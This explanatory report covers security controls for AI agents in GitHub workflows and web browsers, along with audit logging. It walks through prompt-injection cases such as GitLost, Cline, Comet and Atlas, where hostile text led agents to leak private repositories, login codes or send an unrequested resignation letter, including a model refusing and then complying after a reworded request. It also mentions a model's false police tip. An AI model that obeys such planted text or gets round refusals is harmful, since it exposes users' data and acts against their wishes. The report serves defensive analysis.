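The author sets a minimum level, and the MCP gateway removes content below it before the agent sees it. For public repositories, the minimum is automatically set to "approved". A maintainer can raise a stranger's issue to that level by adding a label or, if the author has enabled it, an emoji reaction. A negative reaction overrides a positive one, and nothing overrides a block.

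Filtering text by how trusted its author is is harder to evade than searching for suspicious phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction but can't easily become a trusted member of the project. The filter fails if somebody takes over a maintainer's account. It also conflicts with one of the most popular uses of these agents, sorting issues from the public, which requires reading what strangers write. GitHub therefore tells developers to explicitly set the minimum trust level to "none" for such workflows, which turns the filter off where hostile text is most likely.

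The filter is built on an older security model called decentralized information flow control, which attaches two sets of tags to every piece of data and every agent. Integrity tags record how trustworthy something is, and secrecy tags record where it came from. An agent may read an item only if the agent has all of the item's secrecy tags and the item has at least the integrity tags the agent requires. An agent may write only to a destination that has all of the agent's secrecy tags.

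An agent with permission to read a private payments repository carries that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the write rule would forbid the agent to comment there, whatever the comment contained, and no model would have to detect the secret. The rule would also block harmless public comments, the same trade-off as in the AgentCore rule that would ban public pull requests after an agent reads private data.

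When GitHub Next described GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system enforced only the integrity half of this model. It labelled private data and tracked where it went, but did not stop it from reaching a public destination. GitHub Next acknowledged that integrity filtering therefore "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

### What general availability covers

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October 2026. According to Rojas, the release covers every repository on github.com under the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. It added support for more kinds of self-hosted runners, the option of running the agent in a microVM, and "enclaves" intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. The enclaves are a response to the gap in secrecy enforcement, but it is not clear how completely they close it. GitHub has published no adoption figures since the release.

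The protections cover only the path that GitHub's compiler generates, and workflow authors can bypass it. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If an author gives the agent's job permission to write, the agent can change the repository immediately, without the three-request limit or threat detection. A custom job is an ordinary GitHub job that the author adds before or after the agent. It may hold powerful secrets, and if it uses the agent's output unsafely, it can be exposed to hostile text.

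Authors can also turn off the firewall or sandbox, or pass extra credentials to a tool. GitHub advises them to inspect the compiled workflow, which lists every job's permissions. That is good advice, but a compiled workflow can be long, and people write automation in English partly to avoid reading YAML.

Isolation, egress policy and staged writes reach step 5 on the readiness scale for a workflow that keeps GitHub's defaults. A team that installs a coding agent directly in a conventional workflow gets none of these controls automatically and remains at step 2.

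### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma Security published an attack on Agentic Workflows, which was then in preview. Levi's *GitLost* describes how text in a public issue led the agent to read a file from a private repository and post its contents in a public comment. The attack required no password or programming. It closely resembles Invariant Labs' demonstration from the previous year, except that this agent ran in a pipeline with several layers of protection.

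The attack required a particular configuration. Assigning an issue started the workflow, which read the issue's title and body and could post one comment in reply. The workflow could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones. Workflows don't have this access by default, because the built-in token "cannot access other repositories," according to GitHub's documentation. A workflow author who wants an agent to work across several repositories has to supply a broader token.

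MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the published test files and found that the workflow's declared permissions were read-only and limited to its own repository. The access to the private repository came from a separate personal token that the researchers had created. GitHub had meanwhile removed one reason for storing such tokens. Its *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) describes a change that lets workflows use the built-in token to bill model use to an organization's account. Work across several repositories still needs a broader credential.

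An outsider would also have needed the issue to be assigned, and outsiders normally can't assign issues. Levi writes that an automation assigned it, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers did. The attack would work against a project that assigns new issues automatically, and Levi says it also worked with other triggers.

Accounts differ on which safeguard failed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model first refused the request for the private file, then complied after the researchers added one word that made the request look like part of the existing task. MCP Directory instead blames the threat-detection job, which also relies on a language model to judge whether something looks wrong. The first explanation fits Levi's description better, since he writes that the model reframed its output instead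 of refusing. But if threat detection was running, as MCP Directory believes, it missed the leak too.

The deterministic layers worked as configured. The token was read-only, the firewall did not block the data because it left through GitHub, and the safe-outputs system posted the one comment the author had allowed. MCP Directory observes that the settings controlled which action the agent could take but not whether its text contained material from another repository.

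It is less clear what integrity filtering should have done. Noma tested the attack on its own repositories, and content from an owner counts as "approved". A filter set to that level might have let the researchers' issue through but blocked the same issue if a stranger had filed it. If so, a public project that keeps that default is in less danger than the demonstration suggests, although a workflow meant to answer the public would have to lower the filter level.

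GitHub's public response was limited. Noma had notified the company before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing credentials between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had not added the note and did not respond to questions from The Register. MCP Directory found no code fix at the time. By September, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed exploitation outside the researchers' tests.

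### Design or configuration

Several developers objected to Noma describing GitLost as a vulnerability in GitHub. On the page for the test issue, they argued that the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answered the public. GitHub already advised workflow authors in its documentation to give each workflow access to as few repositories as possible. One commenter compared the setup to a normal pipeline that exposes its secrets to anyone's pull request, which engineers would usually call the owner's mistake.

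A narrower token would have prevented the leak, so the objection is correct on that point. MCP Directory replies that every demonstration of this kind has to create the condition it tests, and that the important question is how many real organizations use a token that broad. Nobody appears to have measured this. One credential for the whole organization is more convenient than 40 narrow ones, so the practice is probably not rare.

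Configuration was the immediate cause, but the design relied on customers to notice a risky combination of settings that software could have detected. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi describes a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. The compiler already rejects write permissions in strict mode, and it could perhaps also warn an author who combines a public trigger, a public comment and a token of unknown scope. GitHub Next had a rule that would have blocked the comment but was not yet enforcing it. GitHub also promotes using the agent across repositories, and its preview announcement quotes a customer, the car retailer Carvana, praising changes that span several of them.

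### The Radware campaign and the Cline compromise

The security company Radware found a campaign in which somebody made 83 posts to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The posts exploited ordinary shell interpolation, a weakness that requires no AI. The campaign still looked much like an attack on agents, because the attacker posted text in the hope that the repositories' pipelines would act on it.

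Some workflows insert text from an event, such as the title of an issue, directly into a shell command. GitHub substitutes the text before the shell starts, so the shell can't distinguish what the workflow's author wrote from what a stranger wrote in the title, and may run both. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the text to the shell as the value of a variable, which keeps it as data. This fix, like parameterised queries for databases, has existed for years, but many workflows still lack it.

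Radware found evidence that the attacker's commands ran in two of the 61 repositories, or about 3%. That rate is low, but an attacker can use a program to post to that many repositories with little effort. The campaign is good evidence that attackers search for weak pipelines at scale. It doesn't show how often they hijack agents, and counting it as an agent attack would exaggerate that problem.

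The February 2026 compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, involved a different agent, running on Claude, that Cline's developers had set up to sort new issues in their repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this second agent, and it could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could take control of it through text in an issue's title.

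The sorting job didn't hold the credentials for publishing Cline, but it shared a build cache with the release workflow that did. Workflows save files in this cache to speed up later runs, so someone who controlled the sorting job could plant files that the release workflow would use. On 17 February, an attacker with a stolen publishing token released an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. This version was available for about eight hours and installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who updated.

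The attacker entered the pipeline through prompt injection, then exploited conventional weaknesses to complete the attack. The Cline agent had far more access than it needed to sort issues. Under the default settings of Agentic Workflows, it would have had read-only access and could only have requested a label or comment. The cache is harder to secure. GitHub's safe-outputs specification separates the agent's stored memory by integrity level, so a run that has read untrusted text can't write to the memory of a more trusted run. For ordinary build caches, GitHub still tells workflow authors not to share writable caches between trusted and untrusted runs, so they must enforce the separation themselves.

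### Triggers, secrets and third-party code

Some of GitHub's newer controls apply to all workflows, whether or not they run agents. Workflow execution protections, part of its 2026 security roadmap, let an organization set central rules for which people and events may start a workflow. Today those rules are spread across the workflow files in each repository, where a single carelessly written file can give an attacker a way in.

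Allowing only people with write access to start a workflow would have kept strangers from triggering Cline's agent and would stop posts like those in the Radware campaign from starting a job. But an agent could then sort the public's issues only if a maintainer first approved each one. The rule also might not stop an attack like GitLost, because if an automation assigns the issue, the workflow starts on the authority of the automation, which the organization trusts.

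The `pull_request_target` trigger has caused particular trouble. When someone proposes a change from a fork (their own copy of a repository), the usual `pull_request` trigger gives the workflow read-only access by default and withholds the repository's secrets. `pull_request_target` instead runs the workflow with the original repository's authority, including access to its secrets and potentially a token that can write. This is safe for simple jobs such as adding a label, but dangerous if the workflow downloads and runs the stranger's code.

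GitHub has restricted `pull_request_target` since 2 November 2026. The change matters for agents because a review agent usually needs a key for its language model, and the safer `pull_request` trigger doesn't supply secrets to workflows from forks. A maintainer who wants an agent to review outside contributions therefore has a strong reason to use `pull_request_target`, the more dangerous trigger. The agent then reads a stranger's code and may have access to other credentials. Agentic Workflows keeps the model's key in a separate proxy, where the agent can't reach it, but this doesn't limit what the rest of the job can do.

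Scoped secrets, also on the roadmap, tie a credential to a particular context, such as a single branch, deployment environment or workflow. A publishing token could then be available only to the release workflow. GitHub also plans to separate permission to change code from permission to manage secrets. Scoping would help a team whose agent runs in the same repository as its release process. It would have helped Cline less, because the attacker reached the release workflow through the cache and could still have accessed a secret tied to that workflow.

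The last control concerns the third-party actions on the runner. Workflows often refer to an action by a version tag, which the action's owner can move to different code. In March 2025, attackers compromised a popular action called tj-actions/changed-files and moved its tags to code that printed pipelines' secrets into their logs. An action can also call other actions, which the workflow's author may never have looked at.

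GitHub's lockfiles prevent a moved tag from changing what a workflow runs, and the compiler for Agentic Workflows already does something similar. Neither safeguard would have stopped GitLost, the Radware campaign or the attack on Cline's agent, because in all three the hostile text arrived while the workflow was running and the reviewed code was unchanged.

### GitLab's controls

GitLab, GitHub's main competitor, also runs agents on its pipeline runners, in what it calls flows. Its most distinctive control is composite identity, in which a flow's token represents both a service account for the agent and the person who started the flow. A request succeeds only if both have access. GitLab builds in this limit, which companies using token exchange have to configure themselves.

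Composite identity would stop a junior developer from using a flow to read a repository that only senior staff can open. It is weaker against an attack like GitLost, because the person who starts the flow is typically an employee with access to private projects. If the service account also has access to those projects, the flow can read them, regardless of the permissions of the stranger who wrote the issue. David C's rule would lower the agent's privileges to those of the text's author, but neither GitLab nor GitHub does that by default.

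GitLab's ordinary pipeline controls are in some ways ahead of GitHub's. GitLab has for years had protected variables, which are available only to pipelines on branches or tags that maintainers have protected. These cover part of what GitHub intends with scoped secrets. A merge request from a fork, GitLab's equivalent of a pull request, normally runs its pipeline in the fork's own project, without the original project's secrets. A list of permitted projects also limits where a job's token works.

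GitLab controls agents' writes mainly through protected branches and human review of merge requests. Like GitHub's pull requests, this keeps an agent's code out of the main branch until somebody accepts it. GitLab does less to control comments and other writes that take effect immediately. GitHub's buffered requests and numerical limits are a stronger design for those.

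## Agents in web browsers

An agent in a web browser can use most of one person's online accounts. Someone may be signed in to webmail, a bank, a shop and an employer's systems at the same time, and the agent may be able to use every one of these sessions. Its access depends on where its user happens to be signed in, whereas somebody chooses which credentials a job in a build pipeline gets.

### The same-origin policy

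Browsers usually keep a website's session token in a cookie, a small piece of data stored for that site, and may send it with requests to that site even when another site's page triggers them. Without a further rule, a script on a recipe page could request the visitor's inbox and read the reply.

Under the same-origin policy, a browser lets a script read data only if the script and the data have the same origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a page's scheme (such as HTTP or its encrypted version, HTTPS), hostname and port number. The browser labels each page's scripts and data with that page's origin. A shop's encrypted and unencrypted pages therefore have different origins, as do its main site and its help site if their hostnames differ.

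The policy restricts reading more than sending. A script can submit a form to another site but normally can't read the response unless that site permits it. The policy also doesn't stop a person from copying an address from an email into a delivery form, because the person chose to do that. Chrome reinforces the policy with Site Isolation, which runs pages from different sites in separate processes, so a hostile page that takes over its own process still shouldn't be able to read another site's data.

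### How agents carry data between sites

An agent reads pages already loaded in the user's browser, and it retains what it read on one site when it moves to the next. If it then types some of that text into a form, the browser doesn't block it, because no script has read data across origins. A person does the same thing when copying a delivery address from one site to another, but when an agent does it, it is possible that nobody decided the data should move.

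An agent can leak private data from one site to another even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a page that embeds a second site in a frame. The user asks the agent to summarize the page and put the summary in a text box. Because the agent can see both sites, it may copy private data from the embedded site into the outer page. In an attack, the agent first handles something private, such as payment details, and later opens a page containing hostile text. Much like a script, the text contains instructions for the agent to write down what it remembers from the earlier site.

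Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark that combines ten categories of pages that hold private data with five categories of pages where the data could end up. Most of the pages are synthetic, and a few are snapshots of real ones. They tested five agentic browsers and six models, and found violations both in ordinary use and under attack.

The proposed remedy, SOPGuard, extends the origin labels to the agent. Data the agent reads gets the label of the page it came from, and text the agent writes inherits the labels of the data it is based on. If the agent tries to write text with one site's label into another site, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. In BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, SOPGuard cut violations on the benchmark to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%, with no significant loss of usefulness.

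This result is encouraging because SOPGuard doesn't have to recognize hostile text. It closely resembles the secrecy tags in GitHub Next's design. It also interferes with legitimate work. For example, someone who asks an agent to copy 30 addresses from email into an order system could face many questions.

### Google's design for Chrome

Google published its design for agents in Chrome on 8 December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control would be "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". The design addresses this risk by combining fixed rules with several models that check one another.

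Suppose a user asks the agent to find a curry recipe and put the ingredients in a basket at an online grocer. A Gemini model, which Google calls the planner, reads the recipe page and proposes the next action. Google trains the planner on known attacks and marks page content so that it gives more weight to the user's instructions than to the page, but Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection.

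A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, but not the unfiltered text of the page. If a comment under the recipe led the planner to propose opening the user's webmail, the critic should veto the action because reading email doesn't help to buy coriander. The planner then gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

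Keeping the web page away from the critic is a good idea, because an attacker can't address the critic directly. The main weakness of this design is that an action can serve the user's goal and still be harmful. If a hostile product page steered the agent towards a more expensive brand of rice, the critic would probably approve the purchase, since buying rice is part of the task. The attacker may also influence the critic indirectly if the metadata includes text from the hijacked planner.

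The next layer limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, a "gating function" that is not exposed to untrusted web content selects the relevant origins and sorts them into two sets. The agent may only read from origins in the first set, such as the recipe site, but may also click and type on those in the second, such as the grocer. Chrome does not pass the planner content from any other origin, including adverts in frames. Before the planner can visit a new origin, a variant of the critic has to approve it.

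These sets would block the simplest form of theft, in which a recipe page sends the agent to the user's inbox. They help less if the user asks the agent to buy ingredients that a friend listed in an email. The agent must then be allowed to read the inbox and write to the grocer's site, so hostile text in another email could make it copy private messages into the grocer's delivery notes, much as the invoice agent could send payment records to an approved host.

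A further rule covers web addresses that the planner writes itself, since an address can contain stolen data. Chrome restricts these to known public addresses. The agent also asks the user before certain steps:

| Step | How Chrome decides to ask |
|---|---|
| Opening a banking or medical site | A fixed list of sensitive sites |
| Signing in with a saved password | Always asks; the model can't see the password |
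| Paying, sending a message or taking another consequential action | The agent tries to recognize the step and pause |

The first two are harder to bypass than the third. Even an attacker who controlled the planner's entire output couldn't remove a bank from the list, but might disguise a consequential action as a trivial one. Chrome also uses a classifier to check each page the agent sees for prompt injection, and Google pays researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches of these boundaries.

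### What Google shipped

Google's first version was simpler than its design. Parker says it tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act. Chrome therefore lacked the read-only category that would let an agent read a recipe site without being able to post on it. Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

In January 2026, Google released the agent to paying US subscribers as "auto browse". A later account from Google Cloud still describes the critic as an isolated model that checks only an action's metadata, and says Google is extending Site Isolation by limiting the agent to origins relevant to its task. It is unclear whether Google has added the read-only set since December 2025.

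The controls that did ship belong at step 5 on the readiness scale, because they come with the agent and the user doesn't have to assemble anything. It is harder to say whether they would hold against a fully hijacked planner. Chrome enforces the list of permitted origins in ordinary code, but a model selects the origins on the list. This is still much stronger than relying on the planner to restrict its own actions.

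### Atlas, Comet and Edge

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, handles logins more simply. When it launched in October 2025, users could run its agent in a logged-out mode, without their existing sessions. Hostile text on a recipe page can't make an agent in this mode read the user's email, because the mail site would show it a sign-in page. This protection doesn't depend on a model's judgment. It reaches step 4, since the user has to choose it.

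Logged-out mode suits research and price comparison, but it rules out most errands that involve an account. It protects only what is behind a login. The agent may still reveal anything the user typed into the request, and on an office network it might open internal pages that require no password. For tasks that need a login, OpenAI relied on other limits at launch. The agent couldn't download files, install extensions or open other applications, and it paused on certain financial sites unless the user was watching.

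Perplexity's browser, Comet, lets its assistant work on sites where the user is signed in. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that Comet stores login credentials only on the user's device. But according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. A user who lets the assistant read a bank statement is therefore sharing it with Perplexity.

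Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode in its Edge browser in July 2025. The assistant can read all open tabs if the user permits it, and Microsoft said it would later be able to use the user's history and credentials for tasks such as making bookings. Microsoft began a limited preview of these actions in the United States in October 2025. Permission to read every tab is convenient for comparing hotels, but it is far broader than the access under Google's plan to choose origins for each task.

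People who don't want to rely on any of these designs can keep a separate browser profile for the agent and sign in there only to the accounts the agent needs. This is a crude, manual version of Google's origin sets. It works well, but few people are likely to bother.

### Flaws in Comet and Atlas

Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet in August 2025. Its researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet followed the hidden instructions, found the user's email address on an account page, fetched a one-time login code from the user's open webmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. An attacker could have used them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

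Comet passed the page's text to the model along with the user's request, without reliably separating the two. The more important failure was that a request to summarize one page gave the assistant access to two other sites and permission to post on the original one. Origin limits like those Google later proposed could have stopped the attack at the webmail step, and requiring the user's confirmation before posting might have stopped it at the last step.

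Perplexity changed Comet within days of Brave's report, but Brave found the first fix incomplete. Further tests in August suggested that a second fix worked, and Brave published its findings. Brave then added a note saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully protected Comet against this type of attack.

OpenAI found a comparable flaw in Atlas itself, using an automated attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to find attacks before criminals do. In one demonstration, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks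 and released an update.

A login restriction wouldn't have helped here, because the task required access to the inbox. The agent also used only one site, so origin limits would have allowed the message. The best remaining defence is to show each email to the user before sending it, since the user would easily notice an unexpected resignation letter.

In a December 2025 post that Fortune (2025) reported on, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company advises people to use logged-out mode when a task doesn't need an account, read confirmation requests carefully and give narrow instructions.

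The comparison with scams is partly fair, since people still use email despite fraud, and banks and mail providers keep losses tolerable with limits that victims can't change. But a trick that works on one copy of an agent is likely to work on many others until the vendor updates it, whereas people may differ in what fools them. This strengthens David C's case for safeguards outside the model, such as the logged-out mode that OpenAI leaves optional.

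### Measured attack rates

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) tests attacks that appear in what an agent sees on a page. Part of the study used pop-ups with explicit instructions, taken from an earlier benchmark, VPI-Bench. The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to follow the injected instruction and, separately, how often it completed the attacker's task.

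| Attack pages | Defence | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench pop-ups | None | 98.8% | 35.1% |
| VPI-Bench pop-ups | Defensive prompts | 97.1–98.2% | 35.1–38.0% |
| The researchers' own pages | Various | – | 15.9–92.0% |

Defensive prompts made almost no difference against the pop-ups. The agent completed less than it attempted, mostly because it failed to finish what it had started. This is poor protection because a more capable agent might finish. The researchers' own pages were more effective than the pop-ups even before anyone adapted the pages to a particular defence. One defence held completions to 15.9%, but attackers succeeded in at least 70% of runs against most of the other defences for which the study gives figures.

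These rates describe a small model and shouldn't be read as the odds for somebody using Chrome or Atlas. An earlier test, run by Anthropic in August 2025 on its own agent for Chrome, is closer to a commercial product. It used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. Claude Opus 5's later clean result in Anthropic's own browser scenarios suggests great progress, but the November study showed how much the choice of attack pages can change a result.

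Detectors face a similar problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect prompt injection in browsers, warns that a fixed set of attacks understates what an attacker can do. It records when each injection was detected in real use, which should help researchers check whether a detector that recognizes older attacks also catches newer ones. It also tests different browser views, because an agent may read a page's code, a simplified outline of its contents or a screenshot, and text hidden in one may be visible in another.

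### Signing an agent's requests

The controls described so far protect the user. Website operators have their own reasons for wanting to know when an agent is visiting. A shop may want to limit how fast agents send requests, and a police force might want to set aside tips submitted by software, such as the one Anthropic's model submitted in Philadelphia.

Most sites rely on two weak clues to identify a program, its User-Agent and its IP address. The User-Agent is a line of text in which a program states what it is, and any program can fake it. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that cloud companies rent the same IP addresses to many customers, so an address reveals little about who is using it. Setting up a secret password between each agent and each site would be impractical across the whole web.

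Meunier, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose cryptographic signatures instead. Their draft belongs to the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group and builds on RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing HTTP messages. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed place on its website.
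2. For each request, the agent's software signs selected parts, which must include the name of the site it is contacting or the full address of the page. It adds the signature and a header saying where to find the public key.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can apply whatever rule it has for that operator, such as a speed limit or a block.

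A signature tied to one shop's name is useless at another shop. Someone who intercepts a signed request might still resend it to the same shop, so signatures need to expire quickly.

A valid signature proves that the request was signed with a key published at a particular web address. If the address belongs to a well-known company, the site has good evidence that the company's software sent the request. According to Meunier and Major's draft, a signature does not show that the agent is benign or that the request is authorized. A hijacked agent's requests would still carry a valid signature. The signature also doesn't identify the person behind the agent or show that the person agreed to the action, which is the purpose of OAuth delegation.

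The system also depends on agents choosing to sign their requests. Unsigned requests will look like those of an ordinary browser, so sites can use signatures to admit agents they trust, but not to detect agents that don't want to be recognized. An operator can also abandon a web address with a bad reputation and start again at a new one. The draft doesn't try to prevent this, because it is for "honest clients that want to be recognised".

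OpenAI has signed the requests of its cloud-based ChatGPT agent since 2025. Signing is easier for a cloud-based agent because the private key can stay on the company's servers. A browser such as Comet runs on the user's computer, and if every copy contained the same key, somebody would soon extract it. Giving each copy its own key would avoid that but could let websites track individual users.

The working group's draft dates from 1 September 2026 and isn't yet a standard. Even once it becomes one, agents and sites will be free to ignore it. Whether an agent has to identify itself is a legal and commercial question, which Amazon and Perplexity have been disputing for more than a year.

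### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its browser, Comet, was shopping for a customer. Amazon also alleged that Comet passed itself off as ordinary Chrome and that Perplexity had changed the browser to get around a block.

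Amazon argues that companies offering to buy things from other businesses should "operate openly" and accept a refusal. It compares Comet to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and says that Comet gives customers a worse shopping experience. Perplexity regards the assistant as an extension of the customer, acting with the customer's permissions and having no more duty to announce itself than the customer's browser does. It said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Payments Dive, and that Amazon's real concern was losing the chance to show people adverts.

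Neither a delivery app nor an ordinary browser is a very good analogy for Comet, Perplexity's browser. A delivery app has its own relationship with the restaurant, whereas Comet uses the customer's Amazon account from the customer's own computer. Unlike an ordinary browser, Comet decides what to click, and those decisions come from Perplexity's servers.

On 9 March 2026, a district judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The order had little practical effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended it about a week later.

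On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The court decided that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so it is the customer who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but on the evidence before the court, they never contact Amazon's servers directly. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

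The judges also worried that if using an agent without a site's permission were hacking, ordinary shoppers could face criminal charges. Facebook's earlier court win against a company called Power Ventures didn't settle the matter, because Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers itself.

The ruling is narrow, as McCarthy stresses, and doesn't give agents a general right to hide. The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" and the facts of this case. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs in the vendor's cloud and contacts a shop from there. The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that this leaves the customers themselves exposed, and that both outcomes have drawbacks. People may break rules they never read if sites can ban agents by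 contract, but a site's clearly stated refusal counts for little if they can't.

Amazon asked the appeals court to intervene again, but the judges refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This is the latest ruling in the case, which has returned to the district court.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence about its own servers contradicts. The August ruling depended heavily on how Comet works, so this new evidence could be very important.

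Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and told customers who sent Muse to its store that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Muse launched, Meta said the assistant can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Before the block, Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service.

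The block shows that a large company can sometimes recognize an agent that doesn't identify itself. A small shop without Amazon's engineers would find this much harder, so it would benefit more from signatures. Meta and Perplexity, however, have an incentive not to sign their agents' requests. Signing would answer Amazon's complaint about disclosure, but it would also make the agents very easy to block.

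## Recording which agent did what

Amazon wants to know when an agent is shopping for one of its customers. Companies similarly need to know when their own agents have acted, though often only when they have to work out what went wrong.

Suppose the company with 25 developers finds private code in a public pull request. An investigator needs to know which agent acted, which model and version it ran on, who it was working for, what input prompted the action, which tool call carried it out and what effect it had. The model version matters because resistance to prompt injection varies widely between models, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. The input matters most for preventing a repeat, because other agents may have read the same text.

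### Tracing a leak through ordinary logs

In this case, the agent ran on a developer's laptop with the developer's login, so the pull request appears under the developer's account. The commits (saved sets of changes) carry the developer's name because the agent used the developer's settings for Git, the program that tracks versions of the code. The code host's log shows that the developer's token was used to read the private repository a few minutes earlier, from the developer's usual internet address. These records are equally consistent with the developer leaking the code on purpose.

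| Question | What the ordinary records show | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | The developer's account | Any sign of an agent |
| Which model version? | Nothing | Everything |
| For whom? | The developer | Whether the developer asked for this |
| Which input? | The public issue as it reads today | The text the agent read, if somebody has edited the issue since |
| Which tool call? | Requests that reached the code host | Commands that ran only on the laptop |
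| What effect? | The public pull request | Very little |

The chain of evidence has a gap at the first question, and only the effect is well documented. The agent's harness usually keeps a transcript on the laptop with enough detail to answer most of the other questions. But the transcript is an ordinary file in the user's home folder, so an agent running without a sandbox can edit or delete it.

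If an agent had its own identity, the log would show the agent's name, and delegation would add the developer's. Neither would identify the input that led to the request, such as a sentence in an issue, because the token contains no information about that input.

### Audit logs that mark agents

An audit log is a service's own record of the requests it receives. A hijacked agent can't change the entries unless it has an administrator's credential. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records the identity behind each call, the time, the source address and details of the request. When a program assumes a role, it supplies a session name, which appears in the log. A trusted launcher could put the run number in that name, so that the log distinguishes run 4127 from run 4128. But if the agent assumes the role itself, it can choose any name.

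The default logs also have gaps. AWS keeps 90 days of administrative events without any setup, but it records reads of individual stored files only if the customer turns this on and pays for it. Google Cloud also leaves most of its data access logs off unless the customer enables them. Either provider's default logs would show an agent deleting a database, but they might not show one reading 10,000 customer files.

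GitHub explicitly marks agents' events in a company's audit log. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each of these events has one field that marks the actor as an AI agent and another that identifies the person who initiated the event. Events from an agent session also include the session's ID. Company administrators can filter for Copilot's activity over the last 180 days. The investigator can answer two of their questions directly from these records, but the model version and the input aren't among the key fields GitHub lists. The marking presumably also depends on GitHub recognizing the agent, so an agent that uses a developer's personal token would still look like the developer. The monitoring company Datadog offers something similar for its own agents. Its *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* explains how customers can trace an agent's action to the user who authorized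 it.

Cantina, a security company, notes that GitHub's audit log leaves out prompts that users send to Copilot on their own machines. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a separate GitHub feature that fills much of this gap by giving companies the prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot's cloud agent, command-line tool and code editors. The preview is only for enterprise customers that manage their employees' GitHub accounts, and an administrator has to switch it on. The company can stream the data to its own log system or download the last 48 hours.

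Forty-eight hours is very short for an investigation. Anthropic, for example, took ten weeks to discover its model's false police tip. A company that wants to look further back has to set up the stream before an incident. Matching streamed records to the audit log may also take some work, because GitHub's list of fields for a streamed record includes a user ID and a request ID but not the audit log's session ID.

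### Commits, build attestations and traces

Git stores an author's name and email address with each commit, and both are plain text that anyone can set. A co-author is recorded as a line in the commit message. Someone can therefore make a commit that appears to come from Copilot by copying its name and address.

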